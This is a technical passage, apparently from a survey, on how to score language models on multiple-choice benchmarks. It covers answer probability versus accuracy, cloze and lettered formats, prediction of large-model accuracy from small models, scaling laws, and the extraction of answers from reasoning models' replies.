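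Five choices changed at once, so the example doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the score. The format is a likely cause. Models of this size can seldom connect a letter with its option, and in the lettered format answer probability depends heavily on how readily a model writes a letter at all. Translated English text may contain more pages that look like exams, which would make models trained on it more likely to write a letter. The per-character correction can't be the cause, because a letter has only one character. Neither setup combines the cloze format with answer probability, as the study recommends. The study also doesn't include large models trained on the same six datasets, which could show whether either ranking was right.

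### Does answer probability still win in larger models?

Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison on checkpoints of three larger multilingual models: Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Option and measure | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, average | 93 | 63 |
| Answer probability, monotonicity | 92 | 44 |
| Answer probability, ranking consistency | 92 | 52 |
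| Accuracy, average | 6 | 37 |
| Accuracy, monotonicity | 9 | 53 |
| Cloze format, average | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered format, average | 20 | 38 |
| Lettered format, monotonicity | 2 | 30 |
| Lettered format, ranking consistency | 33 | 71 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that answer probability remains the strongest score, with an average win rate of 63% across monotonicity, ranking consistency and non-randomness. But it won fewer than half of its comparisons on monotonicity and barely more than half on ranking consistency, so it must have won about 93% on non-randomness to reach that average.

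That measure favours answer probability over accuracy because the study subtracts the full chance level from accuracy but sets the chance level for answer probability to zero. On the plant question, replacing that zero with the score expected from a randomly drawn answer key would cut answer probability's non-randomness by 84%, regardless of the noise.

Answer probability might still come out ahead with a fairer baseline, and the researchers could check this from their stored log-likelihoods. Without that check, the results for larger models show the two scores following training about equally well. The small-model results don't have this weakness, because answer probability also won 92% of its comparisons on the two measures that don't use a chance level.

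The change may occur because more of the improvement later in training comes from ruling out distractors, which answer probability doesn't measure.

The evidence on model size is thin because three models give only three pairs to rank, and the models also differ in architecture, training data and length of training. Qian and colleagues call the differences between small and large models suggestive. They also found that the overall scores of setups at the two sizes were only moderately correlated, with rank correlations from 0.30 in Norwegian to 0.66 in Finnish.

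The researchers' broader caution also applies to the small models. No one knows the correct setup in advance, so the researchers use the three measures as a proxy and chose to weight them equally. A setup could do well on all three but measure a narrow ability, or miss differences between datasets that matter later.

### When the lettered format becomes useful

The best format also depends on how far training has progressed. *IronLLM* (2026) plots two models' scores in both formats early in training. The cloze curves are smooth and clearly separate the two models, while the lettered curves cross repeatedly and stay near 25%. The paper therefore uses cloze scores to monitor early training and lettered scores to report results for the finished base model.

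The change comes after different amounts of training for different models. In Madaan and colleagues' experiment, the lettered score of a 13-billion-parameter model jumped at around 800 billion tokens. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites SmolLM2, a small model that began to beat guessing on lettered MMLU only after six trillion tokens. The language of the test can also delay progress. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) tracked SmolLM3-3B, whose training text was only partly Portuguese, on a set of Portuguese benchmarks. On some of them, the model needed between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens to score clearly above the baseline.

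A late jump in the lettered score may mean that the model has learned the format rather than the subject. *Gamayun's Path* reports that small models with relatively little pre-training, such as Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, improve considerably on lettered tests during instruction tuning, while models trained on more than ten trillion tokens improve little or not at all. Gamayun was limited to 2.6 trillion tokens, so its developers generated four multiple-choice questions per document for a set of web documents and used them to teach the format after pre-training.

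Accuracy has a different problem at the top of the scale. The next table gives Heineman and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratios for the usual scores at four sizes of OLMo 2. The spread used in these ratios comes from at least eight open models trained with similar amounts of computing power.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
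| PIQA | 14.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

On HellaSwag, the noise falls slightly from the smallest model size to the largest, but the spread between models falls from 18% of their average score to under 3%. The largest models all do well, so the test barely separates them. Accuracy therefore seems most useful after models score clearly above chance and before their scores bunch together near the top.

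Ettinger and colleagues used two test suites for Olmo 3, one scored in bits per byte for experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters, and one with ordinary scores for the main training run. To choose the tasks in each suite, they tested models across a ten-million-fold range of training compute and looked for tasks that showed progress in small models and weren't yet saturated in large ones. They left BoolQ out of the main suite because models kept switching between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no" from one checkpoint to the next.

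## Which small-model score best predicts large-model accuracy?

A developer comparing training datasets wants to know which one will produce the more accurate large model. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested how well five small-model scores predict large-model accuracy. The bits per byte results don't show which score predicts accuracy best, because they tested each score only as a predictor of itself.

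The study used 25 datasets built from public collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb. Some leave out one source, some mix two collections, and others keep only the pages that a quality filter rates highly. On each dataset, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, or 1,050 models in total. The target is the accuracy of the one-billion-parameter models, averaged over the seeds, on the ten OLMES benchmarks in cloze format. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models correctly predict which dataset gives the higher target accuracy.

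The simplest method is to train one small model on each dataset and rank the datasets by the models' accuracy. When accuracy is averaged over the ten benchmarks, models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of dataset pairs in the same order as the target models do. Each small model takes about 2% of the compute used to train a target model. Stopping a larger model early works as well as fully training a smaller one with the same compute.

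How well small models predict large-model accuracy varies widely by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, even tiny models give consistent predictions. On BoolQ, predictions are barely better than guessing unless they come from partly trained versions of the target models. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, predictions are of little use below a certain amount of compute, then improve steadily above it.

### The five scores

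| Score | How it treats distractors | In small models | Near the target size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | ignores them | at least as good as the others at most sizes | flat, sometimes falling |
| Total probability | adds their probability | at least as good as the others at most sizes | flat, sometimes falling |
| Probability among the options | penalises their probability | behaves like accuracy | tends to overtake |
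| Margin | penalises the best one | behaves like accuracy | tends to overtake |
| Accuracy | checks whether one came first | often close to guessing | tends to overtake |

Answer probability and total probability improved predictions on five of the ten benchmarks. On the others, the five scores performed nearly the same. With one of these two scores, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag using 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what it takes to train a ten-million-parameter model. The HellaSwag result is especially useful because it shows that a score based on the correct answer's probability can predict which large model will be more accurate, as well as which will have the higher value of that same score.

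The small-model scores that predict large-model accuracy well are the ones that don't penalise probability on the distractors. Developers often explain such results by saying that smooth scores are less noisy than right-or-wrong ones. That can't be the whole explanation here, because probability among the options and the margin are also smooth, yet they behave like accuracy.

The ranking of the two groups of scores reverses between a tenth of the target model's compute and the full amount. A developer who can train small models with at least a tenth of the target's compute may therefore get better predictions from plain accuracy.

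(Anyone repeating the study should check the length correction. The paper's formula divides the probability itself by the number of characters, whereas the usual method divides the log-likelihood. For "carbon dioxide" in the plant question, the first gives 0.002 and the second 0.779. Magnusson and colleagues report similar trends under every length correction they tried.)

### Spread and noise

A small experiment can rank two datasets correctly only if the difference between them is large compared with the noise. Suppose the datasets' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation *S*, and each small run adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. If the true ranking is the same at both sizes, the expected decision accuracy is

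$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{S}{\sigma}$$

This gives a decision accuracy of 75% when the spread equals the noise, 85% when it is twice the noise and 90% when it is three times the noise. Reaching 80% requires a spread about 1.4 times the noise, and each further percentage point requires a larger increase than the last.

Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to measure the noise between seeds and the spread in scores between models trained on different datasets. MMLU is easy to predict because its noise is low, and ARC-Easy because its spread is wide. Scoring by answer probability often reduces the noise or widens the spread. For example, it has low noise on HellaSwag and a wide spread on SocialIQA.

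The large-model accuracy being predicted is also noisy. For some datasets, the accuracy of the one-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points on most benchmarks. Averaging three seeds reduces that to about 1.2 points, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes rank two similar datasets differently from the measured accuracies.

The same study includes tests that aren't multiple choice. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, small models' accuracy was useless for choosing data, but the probability they gave to the reference solution predicted large-model accuracy about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, neither score helped predict large-model accuracy. Decision accuracy there passed 80% only when the researchers scored the large models by answer probability too, so a comparison using only answer probability would have hidden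 this failure.

### Why does total probability work at all?

Total probability doesn't use the answer key. Dividing it by the number of options gives the answer probability a tester would get on average by marking a random option as correct. So knowing the correct answers adds surprisingly little when using small models' scores to predict large-model accuracy.

Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the explanation is exposure to the subject of the test, and this fits the study's design. A dataset with many pages about plants makes "carbon dioxide", "oxygen" and "nitrogen" all more probable after a question about plants. A tiny model trained on it can't yet separate the right answer from the others, but a larger model trained on the same pages has a better chance of learning to do so. Total probability may therefore measure the dataset's contents more than what the small model has learned.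 It would lose its advantage for models near the target size because they have begun to separate the options, which accuracy measures directly.

If this is right, total probability should fail when datasets cover the same subjects but differ in reliability. A collection of pages claiming that plants take in oxygen to make sugar could score as well as a good textbook. Filtering data to raise the score would also be risky, since adding any text with the test's vocabulary could raise it. The 25 datasets mostly differ in source and filtering, so they don't test either case.

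### From compute to loss to accuracy

A ranking at one size can't foresee that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Scaling laws could, in principle, because they extend each dataset's trend to the target size. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used such a law to predict error averaged over many tasks, with 20 times less compute than the target models needed. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, then used the two-step method described earlier to predict accuracy on individual multiple-choice benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues simplified its first step by replacing the separate terms for model size and data with one for training compute, *C*:

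$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

*L* is again the loss on the correct answers. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and *A* and α set how fast the loss approaches it. In the second step, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that starts near *b*, roughly the chance level, and rises towards *a* + *b* as the loss falls. $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and *k*, which is negative, sets how steep the rise is.

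Errors in the first step carry over to the second. Suppose *a* is 0.65, *b* is 0.25, *k* is −5 and $L_0$ is 1. A loss of 0.90 gives an accuracy of 65.5%, and a loss of 0.95 gives 61.5%. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss therefore changes the predicted accuracy by 4 points, before counting any error in the curve itself.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted their version to 16 small models and forecast the accuracy of OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1% of the two targets' combined compute. Forecasts were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA, and the average error over eight benchmarks was about 4 points. They also tried an intermediate loss that accounts for the distractors. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this lowered the error on four benchmarks and raised it on the other four. The relative error fell from 7.8% to 0.2% on OpenBookQA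 but rose from 0.7% to 20.2% on MMLU.

### Why the scaling laws didn't beat a simple ranking

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, and none gave better decisions than a ranking at one size for the same compute. These are the average errors in predicting the one-billion-parameter models' accuracy for six of them:

| Variant | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Two steps, with an added point at zero loss and 100% accuracy, later checkpoints only | 2.6 |
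| Two steps, three parameters in the first | 3.1 |
| Two steps, without the remaining loss *E* | 3.2 |
| One step from model size and data | 17.4 |
| One step from compute | 42.3 |
| Two steps, with separate terms for model size and data | 65.4 |

These errors, including the 2.6 points, come from fits that used every model size below one billion parameters. Training all those models takes nearly 80% of the compute needed to train the target model.

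An average error of 3 points is large when the best and worst of the 25 datasets are only 7.6 points apart in average accuracy. The part of the error shared by all datasets doesn't affect their ranking. But each dataset has its own fitted curve, and small errors in the curves can easily reverse the order of two datasets with similar accuracy.

Ranking datasets at one small size cannot account for datasets that overtake each other by the large size, but its high decision accuracy suggests that few truly do. The measured curves often cross, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily separate real crossings from noise.

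The problem with the worst variant is that every model in the study was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so model size and training data grew together and a fit can't separate their effects.

The one-step failures may also come from the choice of curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the opposite result with a simpler formula. They corrected accuracy for chance, called the result *Q*, and fitted only two constants:

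$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Krajewski and colleagues also left out models less than 5 points above chance. When they predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, the average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models well but forecast badly, which they attribute to errors building up across the steps. The choice of intermediate score made little difference, and log probability, general loss and the Brier score all tracked accuracy with an R² above 0.95.

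Their experiments used only two training mixtures, so they don't show whether the direct formula would be any better for choosing among 25 datasets. Magnusson and colleagues released their results, so testing the formula on them would take little work.

Not every benchmark follows a simple scaling curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that transformed scores closely fit a linear law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies observed so far. Over 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44% better on average than S-shaped scaling laws did.

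### Training settings can reverse a ranking

Even a good score can mislead if the experiment's training settings favour one dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. DCLM did better at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both validation loss and average accuracy over five benchmarks.

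One objection to comparing datasets under identical settings, as DataDecide does, is that developers usually tune the settings for the dataset they choose. The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation with the validation loss of tuned one-billion-parameter models above 0.95. That result doesn't show that small models trained this way predict benchmark accuracy equally well.

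### What does 80% agreement guarantee?

Decision accuracy gives every pair of datasets equal weight, but a developer usually picks one dataset. In the earlier example, where large models scored 61% on dataset A, 66% on B and 63% on C, the small models got two of the three pairs right and ranked B, the best dataset, first. Small models that ranked them C, B, A would also get two pairs right, but the developer would pick C, which scored 3 points lower than B. The gap between the chosen dataset's score and the best available score is called regret.

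*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the largest regret possible at a given level of agreement. For DataDecide, it ranks the datasets by small-model accuracy at each of the 13 smaller sizes and chooses the top one. A ranking that puts the worst dataset first but is otherwise perfect gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, a decision accuracy of 92%. No size exceeded 89%, so none of the published figures rules out choosing the worst dataset and losing 7.6 points.

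This is a worst case, and a real small model is unlikely to make only that mistake. In practice, the dataset that small models ranked first was within one point of the best at only 4 of the 13 sizes.

A high correlation between small-model and large-model accuracy doesn't guarantee good dataset choices. Viola considered a developer who picks a separate dataset for each benchmark, where the worst possible choices would lose 12.1 points on average. The 530-million-parameter models' accuracies had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the target models, but a correlation that high doesn't rule out losing the full 12.1 points. Much of it can come from some benchmarks being easier than others for models of both sizes, which doesn't help a developer choose between datasets.

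Weighting each ranking mistake by its accuracy gap gave a tighter limit on regret, from 10.2 points for the smallest models to 5.0 for the 530-million-parameter ones. This weighted measure also tracked actual regret slightly better than the share of correctly ordered pairs did (Kendall's tau of 0.87 against 0.82). So the share of correctly ordered pairs is a reasonable guide to which model size chooses better, though it doesn't limit the regret from a particular choice.

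The audit covers only one small-model score, accuracy. Compared with accuracy, answer probability could order more pairs of datasets correctly but lead to a worse final choice, or order fewer correctly but lead to a better one. It seems sensible for a developer to use small models as a first filter, then train somewhat larger models on the few highest-scoring datasets.

### Scoring a worked solution

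More recent methods score the small model on an explanation of the answer instead of the answer's few words. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, call theirs rBridge. A much stronger model first writes out its reasoning for each question. The small model then reads this text, and the score is its negative log-likelihood, with each token weighted by how confident the stronger model was in it:

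$$\text{weighted loss of token } i = -\,w_i \log p(y_i)$$

The weights are meant to emphasise steps that matter for the solution over formatting and wording. The small model doesn't have to solve the question, which it usually couldn't do.

Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on DataDecide's 25 datasets, using small models of 3.7 to 98 million parameters. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% and matched the decisions of the five older scores with 100 to 733 times less compute. The test used only two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, so the 80.8% isn't comparable with an average over all ten benchmarks.

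A second experiment used one-billion-parameter models to predict the accuracy of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks. Three are multiple choice (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and the science part of MMLU Pro), and the others test mathematics and programming. For the 13-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the R² with large-model accuracy was 0.97 for rBridge and 0.20 for small-model accuracy. But each data point compares two models after the same amount of training on the same data. Both scores improve as training continues, so any smooth measure of progress would have an advantage, and the result is weak evidence about choosing between datasets. rBridge's weighting also added little, since the unweighted log-likelihood of the written reasoning had an average R² of 0.867 over the six benchmarks, against 0.874 for rBridge.

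Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried 80 scores of this kind, combining ten measures of each token with eight ways of weighting them. The best on DataDecide checks whether each token of the worked solution is among the small model's five most probable tokens, and gives common tokens more weight. With $m_t$ equal to 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and $w_t$ for the weight,

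$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Unlike rBridge, this method needs only the text of the solution, so a person or a closed model could write the solution. Patel and colleagues used solutions from Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to predict average accuracy on all ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Small-model score | Target benchmarks | Decision accuracy | Share of target compute |
|---|---|---|---|
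| Accuracy at 150M (Magnusson and colleagues) | average of ten | about 80% | 2% |
| Answer or total probability (Magnusson and colleagues) | MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, separately | above 80% | 0.01% |
| rBridge (Koh and colleagues) | average of two | 80.8% | under 1% |
| Top-five tokens, weighted (Patel and colleagues) | average of ten | above 85% | about 0.001% |

The last result is impressive, but Patel and colleagues picked the score from 80 after seeing how well each one ranked these datasets, so some of its lead is probably luck. A fair test would use datasets that weren't used to choose the score. When they ranked finished models on harder reasoning tests, the single score they selected most often was one that gives more weight to rare tokens, whereas the best score here gives them less. The 10,000-fold reduction in compute they report is relative to small-model accuracy. They didn't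 compare their scores directly with answer probability on the ten-benchmark average, although answer probability already predicted results on several benchmarks with much less compute than accuracy needed.

Patel and colleagues also used these scores to forecast the final accuracy of Olmo 3 7B from the first 6% of its training steps. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points across the ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the number of training steps. The new scores gave the best forecast on five benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from training steps was almost exactly right.

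## Do option probabilities match the answers a model writes?

A tester who scores the plant question by the next-token probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" assumes that the reply begins with one of those letters. Instruction-tuned models often begin with something else, such as "Sure" or "The correct answer is". The four letters then share a tiny part of the total probability, and the most probable letter may not be the answer the model goes on to write. A reply can also begin with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". The model may also refuse to answer, or choose a different option after reasoning than it would have chosen immediately.

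### First tokens and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often option probabilities and written answers disagree. They asked six chat models to reply with a single letter and put each question's options in ten different orders. They then used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added Gemma 7B. All these models are old now. The table gives percentages for MMLU.

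| Model | Questions where the methods disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

For Llama 2 7B, the most probable option differs from the written answer on half the questions, but accuracy differs by only six points between the two methods. In many of these disagreements both answers are wrong, and others cancel out because each method is right on some questions the other gets wrong. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the two methods pick the same options.

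Refusals explain some of the gap. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on those questions, while the first-token method still recorded a choice for each one. On a set of opinion-survey questions, where refusals were common, the disagreement rate between the model's first-token choices and its written answers reached 66.2%.

The first token was sometimes not the answer letter. Gemma 7B usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was its third token. When *Look at the Text* scored the third token instead, the model's choices were slightly more stable under rewording, but still less stable than its written answers.

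### Writing the start of the reply

A tester can avoid unwanted openings by writing the first words of the model's reply and then reading the letter probabilities. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tests the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" with eight models on 14 benchmarks. The average gain in first-token accuracy ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. A model may therefore get a first-token score near chance only because it opens its replies in an unexpected way.

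However, a fixed opening also stops the model from working anything out first. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their long-reasoning modes off. When the models wrote freely, they averaged 77.7% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Telling them to answer without reasoning lowered this to about 72.7%, and starting their reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box lowered it to 59.9%. Formatting may explain some of the last drop, because models sometimes left the box empty or corrected themselves after it, and only the first box counted.

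Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't ensure that it writes only the answer, either. On MMLU's humanities questions, Qwen3 32B did so 95.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7%.

### Models that reason at length

For a reasoning model, testers can compare the most probable option before reasoning with the model's final answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence, added the start of an answer and recorded the most probable option. They tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B at two reasoning settings on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, each reduced to four options.

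Models preferred the same option throughout their reasoning on 50% to 68% of the questions, depending on the model and setting. Their answers before and after reasoning therefore differ on at most 32% to 50% of questions, and probably fewer, since a model can switch away from an answer and then return to it. On mathematics problems with no options listed, models kept the same answer throughout on only 8% to 31% of problems.

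Datta and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning is redundant, but the answers that change can matter a lot for accuracy. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), Jo, Lee and colleagues scored five reasoning models on MMLU, first by option likelihood with no reasoning and then by their written answers. They extracted the written answers in two ways. One used the text pattern that worked best for each model. The other queried the model again with the question and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and read the option probabilities at that point. R1-Llama 8B and R1-Qwen3 8B are small models that DeepSeek trained to reason.

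| Model | No reasoning, option likelihood | Reasoning, best pattern | Reasoning, second query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 |

Reasoning seems to add 3.7 points to Qwen3 32B's score with the best pattern and 8.7 points with the second query. More than half of the apparent 8.7-point gain therefore depends on how the tester reads the reply.

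Probabilities taken after the reasoning match the final answer better, but they may be a poor measure of how close the decision was. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) had Qwen3 8B choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer when the two differed. Even when it chose wrongly, it gave its choice an average probability of almost 100%.

### Extracting an answer from text

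The pattern used to extract an answer can change the score a good deal, as Jo and colleagues found when they applied several patterns to the same models on MMLU-Pro:

| How the answer was found | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases such as "The answer is" | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| A letter in brackets | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| The last capital letter standing alone | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
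| Many variants of "the answer is" | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| LM Evaluation Harness's own pattern | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Second query | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

The strictest pattern even puts the 8-billion-parameter model first. A strict pattern misses correct answers, and a loose one can pick up an option that the model mentioned and rejected. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found both errors on arithmetic problems, where three rules applied to the same replies counted 1,159, 1,192 and 720 correct answers. The loosest rule gave the lowest count because it often picked up numbers from the middle of a calculation.

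The errors can also favour some models over others. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern for extracting MMLU-Pro answers found an answer in over 95% of most models' replies, but in only about 70% to 80% of replies from two DeepSeek models. The study also had fallback patterns. A tester who used only the main pattern and counted unmatched replies as wrong would have rejected many correct answers from those two models.

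Alternatively, a second model, called an extractor, can read the reply. On the opinion questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time. Mistral 7B identified it 72% of the time with four examples in its prompt, and 99% after they trained it on about 1,000 labelled replies. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared pattern matching, first-token probabilities and extractors with human readings of the replies. It found that extractors fail to detect when a reply contradicts itself, and sometimes answer the question themselves instead of reporting the reply's answer.

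Experiments by Jo and colleagues give some idea of how much this second error matters. When Gemma 3 1B read Qwen3 32B's reasoning on MMLU, the score was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3 32B read it. A model as small as Gemma 3 1B could not have answered so many questions by itself, so it must have taken the answers from the reasoning. For R1-Llama 8B's reasoning, however, the score was 67.5% with Gemma 3 1B as the reader, 68.8% with R1-Llama itself and 72.1% with Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B may understand messy reasoning better, or it may be correcting wrong answers. It is safer for the tested model to read its own reasoning, as Jo and colleagues recommend.

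*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* prefers option likelihood partly because it needs no extraction and gives the same score every time, but a repeatable score can still fail to reflect the answers users see. *BenchMarker* (2026), which tests GPT, Gemini, Claude and Cohere models, avoids first-token probabilities as too brittle. It asks models to give their chosen option in a structured reply, which also makes extraction easier.

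### Ranking whole statements

Another way to use probabilities is to turn each option into a full statement, such as "What plants take in from the air to make sugar is carbon dioxide", and see which statement the model gives the highest probability. The model is given no question or list of options. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with written answers on 95 open models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, using 88,910 questions from ten datasets. GPT-OSS 20B wrote the statements. In a sample of 900 questions, two other models judged that 99% of the statements kept the original meaning.

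Statement accuracy rose slowly with model size, stayed within a fairly narrow range, and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Written-answer accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often scored higher when ranking statements, but large models scored much higher when writing answers. Written answers became more accurate than statement ranking at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models, though both kinds of model improved at about the same rate.

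Bondielli and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the preferences a model learns from text and its ability to act on them when asked a question. Their control experiment suggests a narrower explanation. On 51 of the models, they also scored each option's likelihood after a prompt containing the question and all the options. This score improved with model size much as written answers did, with no significant difference in slope (*p* = 0.58), so using probabilities instead of written text can't by itself explain the flat curve for statements. Showing the question and the options seems to matter more. A cloze run on the same models, with the question but no options, would help separate the effect of the question from that of the options, but the study doesn't include one.

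The control also doesn't show that option likelihood and written answers are interchangeable. The two correlated at only 0.54 across models, and a non-significant difference between slopes doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. The study doesn't report how often the two methods chose the same option.

The details of the scoring affect both curves. A reply with no readable answer, or with more than one, counted as an error, so part of the steep rise in written accuracy may come from models learning to follow the format. The statement score is the average log-likelihood per token over the whole statement, including the words that all the options share. Suppose the eleven shared words of the plant statement are one token each and the options have the same log-likelihoods as before. If the shared words have a total log-likelihood of −*S*, the averages are

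$$\text{carbon dioxide: } -\frac{S + 3.5}{13} \qquad\qquad \text{oxygen: } -\frac{S + 2.8}{12}$$

The model chooses carbon dioxide if *S* is above 5.6 nats and oxygen if it is below. Its choice therefore depends on how predictable the question's wording is to the model, which is unrelated to what plants take in. Bondielli and colleagues mention correcting for each option's ordinary fluency as a possible next step. They left out reasoning models and closed models.

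### When the interface hides the probabilities

If a company doesn't release probabilities, a tester can ask the same question several times and record the share of correct answers. With a true chance *p* of a correct answer and *k* independent samples, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

The table gives standard errors in percentage points, first for one question that the model gets right 70% of the time, then for a 1,000-question benchmark. The benchmark figures assume, as in the earlier example from Miller, that the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The third column counts only the randomness of the replies, and the last adds the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

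| Samples per question | One question | 1,000 fixed questions | 1,000 questions from a larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Taking 100 samples per question instead of 10 helps a lot for studying individual questions, but hardly at all for estimating general ability. If more questions are available, it is better to use the extra samples on those. Sampling 10,000 questions once each takes the same number of samples as sampling 1,000 questions ten times each, but gives a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 1.0.

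The formula also understates uncertainty when every sample agrees. Ten correct answers out of ten give an estimated standard error of zero, yet a model with a true 74% chance of answering correctly would produce that result about 5% of the time. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) asked medical questions five times each and found no direct relationship between consistency and accuracy.

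The shares from repeated samples can replace $q_i$ in the Brier score, but sampling noise makes the score look worse. On average it adds

$$\frac{1 - \sum_i q_i^2}{k}$$

If a model wrote the four options of the plant question with the shares used earlier, its true Brier score would be 0.856, but the average estimate would be 1.460 from one sample, 0.916 from ten and 0.862 from a hundred. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same number of samples from each, unless the tester removes this excess. With $k \ge 2$ samples, subtracting $(1 - \sum_i \hat q_i^2)/(k-1)$ from the estimate removes the excess on average, where $\hat q_i$ is the observed share of option $i$.

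An option that takes less compute is to ask the model to state its confidence and apply the one-figure Brier rule, which gives an answer stated with 80% confidence a score of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The stated confidence is text that the model writes, so it may not match how often the model gives the same answer again. Repeating some of the questions would reveal any mismatch.

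### Marks for wrong answers and for abstaining

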